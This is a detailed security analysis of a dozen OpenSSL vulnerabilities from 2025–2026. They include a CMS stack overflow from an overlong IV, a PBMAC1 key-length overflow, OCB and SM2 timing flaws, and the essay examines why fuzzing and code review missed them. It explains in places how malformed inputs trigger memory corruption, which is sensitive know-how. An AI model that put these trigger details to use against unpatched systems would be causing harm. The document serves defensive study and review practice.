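A PKCS#12 file stores the readable name of a key or certificate, called its friendly name, in UTF-16, an encoding that uses two bytes for most characters and four for the rest. Most programs expect UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character, so the function `PKCS12_get_friendlyname` passes the name to a converter, `OPENSSL_uni2utf8`. The converter's first pass adds up the bytes that the UTF-8 version needs. The converter then reserves that much memory, plus one byte for a closing zero if the name lacks one, and writes the characters in a second pass.

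The second pass writes each character by calling `UTF8_putc`, which takes the amount of free output space as an argument and returns −1 if the character does not fit. The OpenSSL code instead passed the number of *input* bytes left, up to a maximum of four. This makes no difference for most European text. The letter "A" takes two bytes in UTF-16 and one in UTF-8, "é" takes two in both, and an emoji usually takes four in both. The mistake matters only for characters that grow from two bytes to three, such as the euro sign and nearly all characters used to write Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Thai.

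If a key is named "€", the first pass counts three bytes and the converter reserves four. In the second pass, the converter gives `UTF8_putc` the number of remaining input bytes, 2, as the free space. The three bytes don't fit, so `UTF8_putc` returns −1. The converter adds that to the length, which goes from 0 to −1. It then writes the closing zero at position −1, one byte before the reserved memory.

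The advisory does not mention how long the name must be, but it follows from the code that a name of two or more characters cannot trigger the flaw. Only the last character can fail, because every earlier one has at least four input bytes left, its own two and the next character's two. Each earlier character also adds at least one byte to the length, so the length cannot fall below 0 and the closing zero stays inside the buffer.

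| Name, without a closing zero in the file | Memory reserved | Length after the second pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| € | 4 bytes | −1 | Zero written before the buffer |
| A€ | 5 bytes | 0 | Empty name |
| AB€ | 6 bytes | 1 | "A" |
| €€ | 7 bytes | 2 | Two bytes of a broken character |
| €A | 5 bytes | 4 | Correct |
| é | 3 bytes | 2 | Correct |

A name that already has a closing zero in the file is also safe, because the zero is then the last character. So the out-of-bounds write happens only when the name has no closing zero and is a single character that grows to three bytes. In that case the converter also returns four bytes it never filled, and the application reads whatever they contained before.

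The table also shows that the bug had a visible symptom even without an attacker. A Chinese name without a closing zero lost its last character and part of the one before. But users would have seen this only in programs that called `PKCS12_get_friendlyname`. `PKCS12_parse` converts names differently and avoids the error.

The converter had been safe in an earlier use. In August 2016, people on an OpenSSL mailing list discussed old files with non-English passwords. The code they discussed converted a password to UTF-16 with one function and then to UTF-8 with `OPENSSL_uni2utf8`. The first function produces only characters that need one or two bytes in UTF-8, so the converter always had enough space. The faulty line was already in OpenSSL 1.1.0e, from February 2017, so the flaw was almost nine years old when AISLE reported it.

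The second pass does not check for errors, and the first cannot detect the error that occurs there, because it supplies no output buffer and `UTF8_putc` then ignores the free-space figure. A reviewer could easily accept the code because the first pass does check for errors and has already processed every character, which makes a second check seem unnecessary. Another OpenSSL function that had already measured its output avoided the problem by passing 255 as the free space, with a comment explaining that there was enough room.

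About 94% of the possible two-byte inputs to the converter (61,440 of 65,536) trigger the write, so a fuzzer that passed its bytes straight to `OPENSSL_uni2utf8` would have found the error almost immediately with AddressSanitizer, much as Böck's harness found the Punycode flaw. Very probably none of OpenSSL's harnesses called the converter this way. Even the PKCS#12 harness added in 2026 calls `PKCS12_parse`, which avoids the flaw.

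*Check return code of UTF8_putc* (Pocs, 2025) made the converter return nothing when it receives −1. This stops the bad write but doesn't correct the figure for free space, so the converter returned nothing for a valid name ending in "€", instead of a damaged name. A later copy of the OpenSSL file in OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system, always passes 4 as the free space, which is correct because the first pass has already ensured enough space. Debian's list of changes for April 2026 includes the same file and a PKCS#12 test, so OpenSSL probably made this second correction then.

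The patch is dated 11 December, five days before OpenSSL recorded AISLE's report. AISLE may have been in touch earlier, or OpenSSL's developers may have noticed the unchecked return value themselves without realising what it could do.

Assessments of the danger differ widely. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low because an attacker needs a malicious file and can write only a single zero byte. Vieiro (2026), in *Fix CVE-2025-69419*, a patch for Red Hat's package, described the result as "Arbitrary code execution", and OSV's *CVE-2025-69419* (2026) lists a score of 7.4, which counts as high. The Low rating is better supported. An attacker can't choose the byte's value or position, and with the usual memory allocator on 64-bit Linux PCs that byte is normally zero already. The 7.4 score is also based on a serious effect on secrecy and integrity but none on availability, although the only consequence named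 in the advisory is a crash.

### An unknown cipher in a QUIC program

When a client opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the cipher suites it supports, each as a two-byte number. A server application can register a callback, a function that OpenSSL runs when this message arrives. Some callbacks pass each number to `SSL_CIPHER_find` to get a description of the suite, for example to log it or to choose a certificate.

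For a QUIC connection, OpenSSL used a short function that looks up the number in the general TLS list and then checks whether QUIC allows that suite. In simplified form:

```c
cipher = ssl3_get_cipher_by_char(number);
if ((cipher->algorithm2 & SSL_QUIC) == 0)
    return NULL;
return cipher;
```

If the number is not in the list, the first line returns NULL and the second crashes the program. *ossl_quic_get_cipher_by_char(): Add a NULL guard before dereferencing SSL_CIPHER* (Kubec, 2026) inserted a two-line check between them. The advisory credits Fort with this fix, while the patch lists Kubec, an OpenSSL developer, as its author. Kubec may have committed a fix that Fort proposed.

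TLS allows clients to offer cipher suites whose numbers the server doesn't recognize, so that new suites can come into use gradually. A harmless client newer than the server's copy of OpenSSL could therefore cause the same crash.

OpenSSL had harnesses for QUIC, and a fuzzer can easily change a suite's number to an unknown one. However, the crash happens only if the application looks up the suite's description. To trigger it, a harness would have had to register a callback that calls `SSL_CIPHER_find` for each number in the message, and there is no evidence that any did. Harnesses that imitate a simple server generally miss such flaws because they leave out the optional functions that a more elaborate application would call.

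Static analysis had a better chance, since the mistake spans two adjacent lines and the first calls a function that can return NULL. Either Coverity did not report it, or nobody acted on the warning before AISLE reported the flaw. A person reading the code could also have found it without knowing much about QUIC, but would have needed a reason to look at this function. Someone tracing how a connection is set up would follow packets, encryption keys and timeouts, and would not come across a lookup that exists for the application's convenience.

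Mráz said the flaw was rated Low because QUIC applications seldom call the function and the worst outcome is a crash. MITRE's *NULL dereference in SSL_CIPHER_find() function on unknown cipher ID* scores the flaw 5.9, higher than the line-buffering flaw, because an attacker can reach it over the network. Two days after the fixes came out, MITRE's entries for both flaws recorded no exploitation.

The flaw was also exposed only briefly. The callback runs on servers, and OpenSSL supported QUIC only for clients until version 3.5 added server support in April 2025. The route described in the advisory had therefore existed for about eight months when AISLE reported the flaw.

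### Whether reviewers should have looked here

Of the three, the line-buffering filter was the most excusable to leave out. Its file has a little over 300 lines, less than a thousandth of the library. A specialist could read it in about an hour, but the same is true of hundreds of other files, many of which process untrusted data. Each audit lasted only a few weeks, so skipping the filter was sensible.

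The same argument applies to the QUIC lookup, and later fixes support it. The release notes of OpenSSL (2026) list 49 CVEs fixed in the 3.6 branch between April and September 2026. Ten concern QUIC and, judging by their titles, all are in code that handles traffic from the other end of the connection. They include memory that grows without limit and a double-free that a server could trigger. A reviewer with a week for QUIC would have done more good checking that code than an optional lookup. However, the ten flaws also suggest that the main QUIC code had not received enough attention either, so spending less time on rare uses had not been enough to make common uses safe.

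OpenSSL's case for the Low ratings depends on how other people's programs use the library, which its developers can only estimate. A company may well have an internal program that uses the line-buffering filter on a network connection. The rating would be too low for that company, though no such case has been reported.

The friendly-name flaw is harder to excuse, because a routine test could have exposed it without a security review. The converter exists to handle names outside plain English text, so an obvious test would be to store a Chinese name and read it back through `PKCS12_get_friendlyname`. The text would have come back damaged, and a developer investigating the damage would have traced it to the line that also caused the out-of-bounds write.

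## Flaws that cause no crash

The missing type checks and the flaws in rarely used code can all cause memory errors, which a fuzzer with a suitable harness could have detected. AISLE also reported four flaws that this kind of fuzzing would not reveal, because the program keeps running normally. They cause it to leave part of a message unencrypted, sign only part of a file, reserve too much memory, or take an amount of time that depends on a secret key.

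A fuzzer that watches for crashes does not check whether an answer is right. It can measure time and memory, but its limits must leave room for ordinary inputs, or it will raise constant false alarms. According to the *libFuzzer Integration Reference*, part of the documentation for Google's Chromium browser, libFuzzer's default memory limit is 2,048 MB, and users set its time limit in seconds. The excess memory and the time differences described below are far smaller than these limits.

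### The last bytes of an OCB message

CVE-2025-69418 is a flaw in OpenSSL's code for OCB, a method of using the cipher AES, which encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, on longer messages. OCB also produces an authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect changes to the message. The flaw is in the routine used on processors with special instructions for AES, which most modern PCs have.

OpenSSL's *ocb128.c* contains a fast and a slow way to encrypt whole blocks, followed by shared code for any bytes left over. In simplified form:

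```c
if (stream != NULL) {
    stream(in, out, num_blocks);      /* fast: all whole blocks at once */
} else {
    for (i = 0; i < num_blocks; i++) {
        encrypt_block(in, out);       /* slow: one block at a time */
        in += 16;
        out += 16;
    }
}
if (last_len > 0)
    encrypt_tail(in, out, last_len);  /* the remaining 1-15 bytes */
```

The pointers `in` and `out` mark the current positions in the input and the output. The slow loop moves both forward after each block, but the fast version leaves them at the start. A 20-byte message has one whole block and four bytes left over, so the following happens:

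1. The fast function encrypts bytes 0–15. It receives copies of the two pointers, so it cannot move the originals, which still point to byte 0.
2. The code for the remainder should encrypt bytes 16–19. Instead it takes four bytes from the start of the input.
3. It writes the result to the start of the output, over the first four bytes of the block that the fast function has just encrypted.
4. Nothing writes to bytes 16–19 of the output. If the program uses the same memory for input and output, the last four bytes of the message remain there in plain text.

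The tag is wrong too. OCB computes it from a checksum of the message, and this checksum counts four bytes at the start twice and omits the last four.

Mráz warned that an attacker could read or change the last bytes without detection. The danger of undetected changes seems largely theoretical because, given the code, the recipient cannot decrypt even an unaltered message. The routine has overwritten part of the first block, and AES turns a block with even one wrong byte into 16 bytes of nonsense, so the tag check fails. Probably very few applications used the routine this way, since they would have stopped working as soon as they tried to decrypt such a message. The exposure of the last bytes is a more realistic concern, since an eavesdropper can read them without decrypting anything.

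The error is easy to overlook in the source. The fast function updates the running checksum and another internal value, because the caller passes it their addresses. A reviewer could reasonably assume that it updates the positions too. The reviewer has to compare the two branches line by line, or trace a message whose length is not a multiple of 16, to notice that it doesn't.

Most applications avoid the problem because they use EVP, OpenSSL's general interface for ciphers. An application passes its data to an update function and then calls a final function. In OpenSSL's EVP code for OCB, the update function sends the first 16 bytes of the example to the routine and keeps the other four, which the final function sends in a second call. The first call has no remainder and the second has no whole block, so the pointers' positions don't matter.

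An ordinary test that encrypts 20 bytes this way therefore gets the right result, and so does a differential fuzzer that calls OpenSSL through the usual EVP functions. To find the flaw, the fuzzer would have to call the low-level routine directly, on a processor with the AES instructions.

The same EVP source also has a one-shot function that passes the whole message to the routine in a single call. Programs apparently reach it through `EVP_Cipher`, a less common alternative to the update and final functions. Programs that use `EVP_Cipher` may also have been affected, although Mráz listed only those that call the low-level functions directly. OpenSSL later fixed a second flaw in its OCB code, CVE-2026-45445.

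Pocs (2026), in *File openssl-CVE-2025-69418.patch of Package openssl-3*, made the fast branch move both pointers forward by the number of bytes it has processed. The patch changed one file and added no test. A suitable test would encrypt 20 bytes in one call, encrypt the same 20 bytes as 16 and then 4, and compare the results, with no need for a second library. Even a simple test that encrypted a message with the low-level routine and decrypted it again would have failed on a machine that used the fast branch.

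### A signature on the first 16 MB

Administrators can sign a file with the command `openssl dgst`. With most algorithms, the tool reads the file piece by piece, computes a hash and signs the hash, so the file's size does not matter. But Ed25519, Ed448 and ML-DSA are *one-shot* algorithms in OpenSSL, which means the tool must pass them the whole message at once. It therefore loads the file into memory first, up to a limit of 16 MB.

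According to OpenSSL's manual, "if the input is larger than 16MB an error will occur". But in versions 3.5 and 3.6, a flaw (CVE-2025-15469) caused the tool to sign only the first 16 MB and report success.

Suppose a company signs a 20 MB software update with Ed25519. The signature covers only the first 16 MB, so an attacker can replace the last 4 MB. If the customer checks the file with the same command, the tool again reads only the first 16 MB and accepts the altered file.

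The two mistakes cancel out, so anyone who both signs and verifies with this tool sees nothing unusual. But a program that verifies the whole file through the library rejects the signature, even if the file is intact. Someone who exchanged large signed files with users of other software would therefore have seen an unexplained failure, which makes the flaw easier to notice than its description suggests. The people at risk were those who never saw such a failure.

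The error was in `bio_to_mem`, a helper function that reads data into memory. Before the fix, it read up to 1,024 bytes at a time until it reached its limit or the end of the file, and in both cases returned the number of bytes it had read (Dukhovni, 2026, *File openssl-CVE-2025-15469.patch of Package openssl-3*). The signing code treated only zero or a negative number as an error, so it could not distinguish a complete 16 MB file from the beginning of a longer one.

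A reviewer reading the signing code would have seen a 16 MB limit and an error check, which appear to match the manual. The helper function is in another file, under a comment that said it read the "whole contents" of its source. The other command that used it, `pkeyutl`, either set no limit or used one to read signatures, which are short, so stopping early probably did little harm there. Stopping early became a security problem when the signing tool relied on the same function to reject large files.

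Fuzzing was poorly suited to finding this flaw. OpenSSL's harnesses call the library, but the error was in the command-line program. Fuzzers also work best with small inputs because they run huge numbers of them, and a 16 MB file is very large by comparison. Even if a harness had supplied such a file, signing would have succeeded with no memory error for the fuzzer to detect.

The manual, however, practically describes the necessary test, which is to sign a file one byte longer than the limit and check that the command fails. A more general test would sign a large file, change its last byte and check that verification fails. Changing a byte near the beginning, as a programmer might do out of habit, would not have exposed the flaw.

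Dukhovni's patch makes the helper return an error when the input exceeds the limit and report the length separately. It changed four files, none of them a test.

### A small certificate that reserves 22 MiB

In TLS 1.3, a server can compress its certificate to send less data. The message includes the certificate's uncompressed length, which the client can use to reserve memory. A server that asks clients for certificates can receive compressed ones in the same way.

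OpenSSL already limited the certificates it accepts from the other end of a connection to about 100 KiB, according to its *Vulnerabilities 3.5*. But in CVE-2025-66199, the function for compressed certificates reserved memory before checking the stated length against this limit. An attacker could state a huge length and make the program reserve up to about 22 MiB, roughly 225 times the limit, before the connection failed.

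One such connection is harmless on most computers. A thousand simultaneous connections could use more than 21 GiB, which might exhaust a server's memory. Servers are vulnerable only if they request certificates from clients, which few public websites do. Clients are also vulnerable, but an attacker would need them to open many connections to a malicious server. Both ends must also support the same compression method. These conditions support the Low rating.

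A fuzzer could execute the faulty line without reporting anything because the line used too little memory. Twenty-two MiB is about 1% of libFuzzer's default memory limit, and a harness usually handles one connection at a time. If the rest of the program used no memory, more than 90 such buffers would have to exist at once to reach the limit.

Developers can lower the limit, but even the 300 MB that LLVM, the compiler project that includes libFuzzer, uses to test its out-of-memory detection would have been far too high to catch this flaw. A limit below 22 MiB for the whole process is hardly practical, since a program with sanitizers may need more than that just to start. A cap on individual allocations would be better. A 1 MiB cap would allow ten times the normal certificate limit and still expose this flaw, as long as nothing else in the harness needed a larger block. The fuzzer would also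 have to run a build with at least one of the compression libraries brotli, zlib or zstd.

In CVE-2026-35189, a related flaw from September 2026, a certificate within the 100 KiB size limit can make OpenSSL reserve several hundred MiB of memory, because OpenSSL turns one part of the certificate into much larger data structures. That amount could still be below libFuzzer's default memory limit.

A developer could test for the compressed-certificate flaw with a single message that states a length just above the limit. Such a message made the connection fail even before the fix, so the test has to check why it failed or how much memory the program reserved. *File openssl-CVE-2025-66199.patch of Package openssl-3* (Ustinov, 2026) added six lines that compare the stated length with the limit and reject the message before reserving any memory. This patch did not include a test either.

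Reviewers had a reasonable chance of finding this flaw, because the rule already existed for ordinary certificates and they only needed to check whether the newer function followed it. As with the missing type checks, the developers knew the rule but had not applied it everywhere.

### Signatures whose timing depends on a secret

The fourth flaw is CVE-2025-9231, the timing leak in SM2 signatures on 64-bit ARM processors that AISLE reported in August 2025.

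To sign a message with SM2, a program chooses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, and combines it with the private key. An attacker who learns even a little about the nonces of many signatures can sometimes calculate the key. Programmers therefore try to write *constant-time* code, which performs the same operations in the same order whatever the secret is.

The faulty code computed a modular inverse, the equivalent of division in the arithmetic that SM2 uses. The version AISLE published halves a number until it is odd, which takes three steps for 8 and none for 13. It then takes one of two branches to subtract the smaller of two numbers from the larger, so the total time depends on the numbers involved.

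AISLE's report demonstrated that the leak might be exploitable remotely, but did not include a complete attack. AISLE's *CVE 2025 9231* (2025) reproduces OpenSSL's explanation of the Moderate rating. OpenSSL did not directly support SM2 certificates in TLS, which limited the danger. But a company could add that support with its own module, and the private key might then be recoverable over a network, though nobody had tried this.

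*File openssl-CVE-2025-9231.patch of Package openssl-3* (Mráz, 2025) fixes the flaw by changing only three entries in the table of functions that OpenSSL uses for this curve, so that they point to slower, constant-time versions.

### The leak that remained in the same file

*OpenSSL's ARM64 SM2 Path Leaks a Private-Key Timing Fingerprint* describes another leak in that file, which Abhinav Agarwal (abhinavagarwal07) found in 2026. The leak was in the code that multiplies a point on the elliptic curve by a secret number, the central operation of this kind of cryptography. The code divides the 256-bit secret into 64 four-bit pieces. For each piece, it doubles the current point four times and then adds a value from a table. If the piece is zero, it skips the addition, which saves about 389 nanoseconds.

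A random key contains four zero pieces on average, which saves about 1.6 microseconds, or roughly 2% of the multiplication time, compared with a key that has none. Signing has the same weakness, except that the secret is the nonce and the pieces have eight bits.

Agarwal measured 100 specially constructed keys on an ARM server, in random order. The number of zero pieces and the running time had a correlation of −0.98, so more zeros almost always meant a shorter running time. There was no comparable signal when Agarwal repeated the measurement on an Intel processor, which runs different code for SM2, or tested another curve, P-256, on the same ARM server. These controls make a fault in the measurement unlikely.

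The number of zero pieces reveals only about 3 of the key's 256 bits, and nobody has shown how to recover a key from it. Agarwal suggested that an attacker on the same machine might learn more by observing the processor's cache, but did not demonstrate this.

A reviewer could have found the leak by comparing two files. OpenSSL's P-256 code already avoided the problem by performing the addition for every piece and choosing table entries without revealing which one it needed. The SM2 code did not use this approach. Agarwal traced the ARM code to version 3.2.0, released in 2023, so it was in released versions throughout AISLE's search.

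OpenSSL received the report on 2 May 2026 and replied four days later that it would treat the leak as an ordinary bug without a CVE. Its policy excludes attacks by someone on the same physical machine as the victim. Agarwal objected that many programs using SM2 run in the cloud, where customers routinely share machines. Feng Xue independently reported the same leak on 6 June. On 29 September, OpenSSL published it as CVE-2026-54875 with a Low rating. It is unclear why the developers changed their minds.

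OpenSSL published two related flaws on the same day. The table compares all four.

| CVE | Operation that depended on a secret | Where it occurred | Oldest affected branch listed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9231 | Modular inversion | SM2 on 64-bit ARM | 3.2 | Fort |
| CVE-2026-54875 | Multiplying a curve point | SM2 on 64-bit ARM and RISC-V | 3.4 | Agarwal; separately Xue |
| CVE-2026-77696 | Final arithmetic of a signature | SM2 on all platforms | 1.1.1 | Vladimir Tokarev |
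| CVE-2026-54872 | Preparing the secret for multiplication | Brainpool and other curves without code of their own; SM2 on some platforms | 1.0.2 | Nobody named |

OpenSSL compiles the same SM2 source code for RISC-V, another family of processors, as for ARM. Agarwal checked the RISC-V version by reading the code but did not measure it.

Like the leak fixed in 2025, CVE-2026-77696 affects signing with SM2, but it is in shared code that every processor runs, and it goes back at least to 2018. Someone who followed one signature from beginning to end and checked each use of the nonce would have found both leaks. In 2025, the developers repaired the step that AISLE had reported. It is unclear whether anyone then checked the remaining steps, or whether the people who reported the later leaks used AI.

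### Testing for constant running time

There are two common ways to look for such leaks automatically. One is to run an operation with different secrets, record the times and test statistically whether they differ, much as Agarwal did. The other is to mark the secret data in a memory-checking tool such as Valgrind, which then reports any branch or table lookup that depends on it. The second method doesn't require precise timing, so it can reveal a leak too small to measure on a busy computer. But it also reports harmless uses of secret data, which a developer has to sort out.

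Both methods need to run the code that users will run, and a test on an ordinary PC would not have executed the ARM version of either SM2 operation. It is unclear whether OpenSSL's developers used these methods on SM2. If they did, the tests evidently did not cover the ARM code well enough, since one leak in it lasted about two years and the other almost three.

The result of a timing test also depends on which secrets are tested. Agarwal first tried to repair the multiplication by changing only the way it read the table. With two test keys, the time difference vanished, so a developer relying on that test would have declared the repair complete. With 100 keys, however, the correlation was still −0.97. The functions that add and double points also took a shortcut when given the equivalent of zero, so they finished early.

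Agarwal's control on the Intel processor had a similar limit. It showed only that the running time did not depend noticeably on the number of zero pieces. The effect in CVE-2026-54872 is different and much smaller. It occurs in the general code for elliptic curves, depends on the value of the secret, and takes a very large number of measurements to observe.

Either method would probably have found CVE-2025-9231 on an ARM machine. Valgrind would have been the more direct choice, because the inversion loop branches on secret data at every step.

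## The two most serious flaws, both in newer code

OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve January flaws Low. In the other two, CVE-2025-15467 (High) and CVE-2025-11187 (Moderate), the code used a length stated in a message or file without checking whether the data would fit in its buffer. Heartbleed also came from trusting a stated length. OpenSSL's developers introduced the two newer flaws in 2020 and 2024, long after Heartbleed had made the danger well known and the project had begun requiring a second person to approve every change.

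### An initialisation vector that didn't fit

An encrypted CMS message specifies its cipher and includes some of the values needed to decrypt it. One common choice is AES-GCM, which encrypts the message and computes an authentication tag. AES-GCM needs an initialisation vector (IV), a value that the sender changes for every message so that identical texts encrypt differently. The IV is not secret and is sent with the message.

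OpenSSL reserved 16 bytes for the IV, but the message format has no such limit. The standard, RFC 5084, merely recommends 12 bytes, as a bug report by Baudoin (2015), *The CMS encrypt command uses the wrong ASN.1 encoding*, shows. AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow* reproduces the faulty function. In simplified form:

```c
unsigned char iv[16];

len = get_iv(params, NULL, 16);   /* measure only */
if (len <= 0)
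    return -1;
get_iv(params, iv, len);          /* copy at most len bytes */
memcpy(result->iv, iv, len);      /* copy again */
```

The helper function copies no more bytes than the limit in its last argument, but it always returns the full length of the IV. Suppose a message contains a 40-byte IV:

1. The first call returns 40. Its limit of 16 has no effect, because this call copies nothing.
2. The check rejects only zero and negative lengths, so 40 passes.
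3. The second call uses 40 as its limit and copies all 40 bytes into the 16-byte buffer. The last 24 land outside it.
4. The final line copies 40 bytes into another 16-byte buffer.

All this happens before OpenSSL checks the authentication tag, and an attacker needs no valid key, as Mráz noted in the advisory.

*Correct handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV* (Ustinov, 2026) replaced the two calls with one that copies at most 16 bytes, and made the function fail if the returned length is greater than 16. The patch came with a test message whose 17-byte IV is one byte too long for the buffer.

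### How the error entered version 3.0

OpenSSL 1.0.2 and 1.1.1 do not have the flaw because they did not support AES-GCM in CMS. The command-line tool had briefly appeared to support it. When Baudoin reported that the tool encoded the parameters wrongly, Henson (2015) replied that trying to use GCM was itself a bug, and he changed the tool to return an error.

Jakub Zelenka later wrote the missing support. In June 2019, Zelenka told a user on the project's mailing list that the pull request "just needs a review" and offered to update it once someone was interested (Zelenka (2019), *CMS and GCM*). OpenSSL merged it almost fifteen months later, on 8 September 2020, and released it in version 3.0 a year after that. The commit, Zelenka (2020), *[openssl] master update*, lists Shane Lontis and Mráz as reviewers but does not record what they discussed. It changed 26 files and added 686 lines, so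 the faulty function was a small part of what they had to read.

The commit also contained a correct version of the check. An older function that reads IVs for other ciphers takes the expected length from the cipher, checks that it fits the buffer, and rejects any message whose IV has a different length. Zelenka moved this function elsewhere in the file, so in the published list of changes, the deleted lines of the old check appear directly above the new code that lacks one.

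Zelenka also turned part of an existing function into the helper and removed a comment that read "we return the actual length". The comment was a useful warning, because a programmer could reasonably expect a function with a limit of 16 to return at most 16, and the new code would have been safe if the helper had worked that way. Ustinov's patch added a fuller explanation in three places.

The two calls also resemble a common, safe pattern in C, in which a program measures some data, reserves enough memory for it and then copies it. Here the buffer already exists, so the program doesn't reserve memory. A reviewer who recognised the pattern might have missed the difference.

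Zelenka's tests used only valid messages. They encrypted data with OpenSSL and decrypted it again, using three AES key sizes and several ways of delivering the key. The IVs OpenSSL generates fit the buffer, so these tests could not reveal the error.

OpenSSL's CMS fuzzing harness could not reveal the flaw either, because the harness never decrypted messages. One that decrypted them would have needed an AES-GCM message to start from, and the fuzzer would have had to lengthen the IV and correct the lengths of the items around it. AddressSanitizer would then have reported the write.

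In August 2022, a developer fixed another function in the same file as the flaw. That function could return an IV length outside the permitted range because nothing checked it (Pauli, 2022, *Fix bug in EVP_CIPHER_CTX_get_iv_length()*). The length came from the module that supplied the cipher, and Pauli considered an attack very unlikely. The flawed function, which took its length from a message, stayed unchanged for more than three years.

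### The message type that the first advisory missed

CMS has two formats for messages encrypted to particular recipients. EnvelopedData is the ordinary one, and AuthEnvelopedData adds a field for an authentication tag. The January advisory mentioned only AuthEnvelopedData. On 10 February 2026, Jan Lübbe of the German company Pengutronix reported that EnvelopedData messages could trigger the overflow too, and Mráz published a corrected advisory on 25 February.

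The omission is understandable, because a normal EnvelopedData message doesn't use AES-GCM. The format has no field for the tag, and Zelenka had told the mailing-list user in 2019 that GCM required AuthEnvelopedData. But in Zelenka's commit, both formats share the code that prepares decryption, and this code uses the cipher named in the message to decide how to read the parameters. An attacker can therefore reach the same function by sending an EnvelopedData message that names AES-GCM.

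AISLE's analysis describes an attack with an EnvelopedData message, although its headline names the other format. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether AISLE knew of this attack before Lübbe's report.

Users who had installed the January update were already safe, because Ustinov had fixed the shared function. The corrected advisory mattered to anyone who had relied on the first one to decide whether they needed the update, or who had tried to block only AuthEnvelopedData messages.

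### What an attacker could do

Both buffers are on the stack, the area of memory that holds a function's temporary data and the address where the program continues when the function ends. An attacker who can overwrite this address may be able to make the program run code of their choice.

Modern systems make it difficult for an attacker to run code through this flaw. Compilers can place a random value, called a canary, in front of the return address, and the program stops if the value has changed. Operating systems also load programs at random addresses. According to AISLE, the attacker would probably need a second flaw that revealed the canary or the addresses. Crashing the program is much easier, and AISLE considers that attack reliable. Neither AISLE's analysis nor OpenSSL's advisory demonstrates code execution or reports a real attack.

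The flaw's CVSS score was later lowered from 9.8 to 8.8, which is high rather than critical and matches OpenSSL's own rating. Under the CVSS formula, a score drops by exactly this much if, for example, the attack requires a user to do something, such as open a message. That would fit a mail program better than a server that decrypts messages automatically.

The danger also depends on which functions an application calls. Outlook, Apple Mail and Thunderbird all handle CMS messages, but AISLE pointed out that their cryptographic code may differ from OpenSSL's. Programs that decrypt messages with OpenSSL's older PKCS#7 functions are not affected, because those functions do not supply the structure that receives the IV, so the faulty function stops before it copies anything. Moving from PKCS#7 to CMS, as OpenSSL advised, therefore exposed programs to this flaw.

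### A key length taken from a file

CVE-2025-11187 is in the code that checks the integrity of PKCS#12 files. Such a file usually contains a message authentication code, or MAC. To check the file, a program computes a MAC from the contents and a key derived from the user's password. If the result matches the stored MAC, the password is right and the file is intact.

*Use of Password-Based Message Authentication Code 1 (PBMAC1) in PKCS #12 Syntax* (Kario, 2024), published in May, defined a newer way to do this. A file that uses PBMAC1 specifies how to derive the key, including the key's length and the salt, a string of bytes that the program combines with the password. Belyavskiy wrote the OpenSSL code for it in June (*Implementation of the RFC 9579, PBMAC1 in PKCS#12*, 2024), and it reached users with OpenSSL 3.4 later that year.

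OpenSSL read the key length from the file and wrote that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer. If a file specified a 100-byte key, OpenSSL wrote the last 36 bytes past the end of the buffer.

The buffer was older than PBMAC1 and had been large enough, because OpenSSL normally made the key as long as the hash function's output and the buffer had room for the longest output the library supports. Belyavskiy renamed the length variable from `md_size` to `keylen`, because the length could now differ from the hash size, but did not change the buffer or add a check. The new code is in a separate function that receives the buffer's address without its size, so a reviewer had to look at both functions to see the problem.

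The same function also read the salt without checking its type, the mistake that caused three of the flaws in PKCS#7 messages, timestamps and key files. AISLE's *CVE-2025-11187* describes both errors. Mráz (2026) fixed them in *pkcs12* by requiring a key length of at most 64 bytes and a salt of the right type.

Belyavskiy's tests used three good files and three malformed ones: one with the wrong number of rounds for deriving the key, one with the wrong salt and one with no key length. None specified a key that was too long. Mráz (2026), in *Add testcase for PKCS12 with invalid PBMAC1 key length*, added such a file, whose name ends in "bad-len", together with the fix.

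A file could trigger the overflow without breaking the standard. After the fix, a Red Hat bug report said that OpenSSL now refused to open a file from a public test collection. RFC 9579 recommends a key as long as the hash output but does not require it, so the file's 256-byte key is unusual but legitimate. Opening the file with an unpatched version of OpenSSL would have written 192 bytes past the end of the buffer. If the file was in the collection before the fix, anyone who had opened it with an AddressSanitizer build of OpenSSL would have found the flaw.

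This flaw would have been easier for a fuzzer to trigger than the IV flaw. A typical file stores the key length, 32, in a single byte, and changing that byte to any value from 65 to 127 causes an overflow without altering the size of anything else. In a file of about 2,700 bytes, like those in the tests, roughly one in 11,000 random single-byte changes would cause the overflow. The password does not have to be right, because the program derives the key before it compares the MAC. But OpenSSL had no harness that checked a PKCS#12 file's integrity until 2026.

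Mráz said the flaw was rated Moderate because applications seldom accept PKCS#12 files from strangers. A respondent on the oss-sec mailing list questioned this, arguing that users may find it easier to upload a key and certificate together than to have a service generate the key. The respondent added that developers might let programs accept untrusted files because they expect the files' built-in protection to make them safe. That protection would not help here, since the overflow happens while OpenSSL is checking it.

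The flaw also seems less dangerous than the one in CMS because the attacker has less control over the bytes written outside the buffer. In CMS, an attacker who sends a long IV chooses every one of those bytes. With a long key, the attacker chooses how many bytes overflow, but their values come from the key derivation and are much harder to control.

### How both changes passed review

Paul Dale and Mráz reviewed the PBMAC1 change, according to the merged version published under Belyavskiy's username, beldmit (2024). OpenSSL had therefore followed its review rule in both cases. Each change had two reviewers besides its author, while the change that introduced Heartbleed had only one.

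| | CVE-2025-15467 | CVE-2025-11187 |
|---|---|---|
| Length taken from | The IV in a CMS message | The key length in a PKCS#12 file |
| Size of the buffer | 16 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Date merged | 8 September 2020 | 7 August 2024 |
| Reviewers | Lontis, Mráz | Dale, Mráz |
| Malformed inputs in the original tests | None | Three, none with a long key |
| Time from merging to AISLE's first report | 5 years and 3 months | 13 months |

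Both changes extended code in which OpenSSL had determined the length. The cipher fixed the size of an IV and the hash function fixed the size of a key, so buffers sized for the largest cipher or hash were safe. The new formats let the sender choose the length. RFC 5084 and RFC 9579 only recommend values, so a developer who followed them carefully would not have found the maximum, which came from the size of OpenSSL's own buffers.

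Reviewers also had to judge whether each feature worked, followed its standard and fitted into the rest of the library, and valid messages and files were enough for most of that. The tests had a similar focus. Even the malformed PKCS#12 files were mainly used to check that OpenSSL would reject a bad MAC. To find the overflows, a reviewer had to trace where each length came from and compare it with the size of the buffer. Security reviews normally include this check, but the commits do not show whether anyone did one separately from the ordinary code review.

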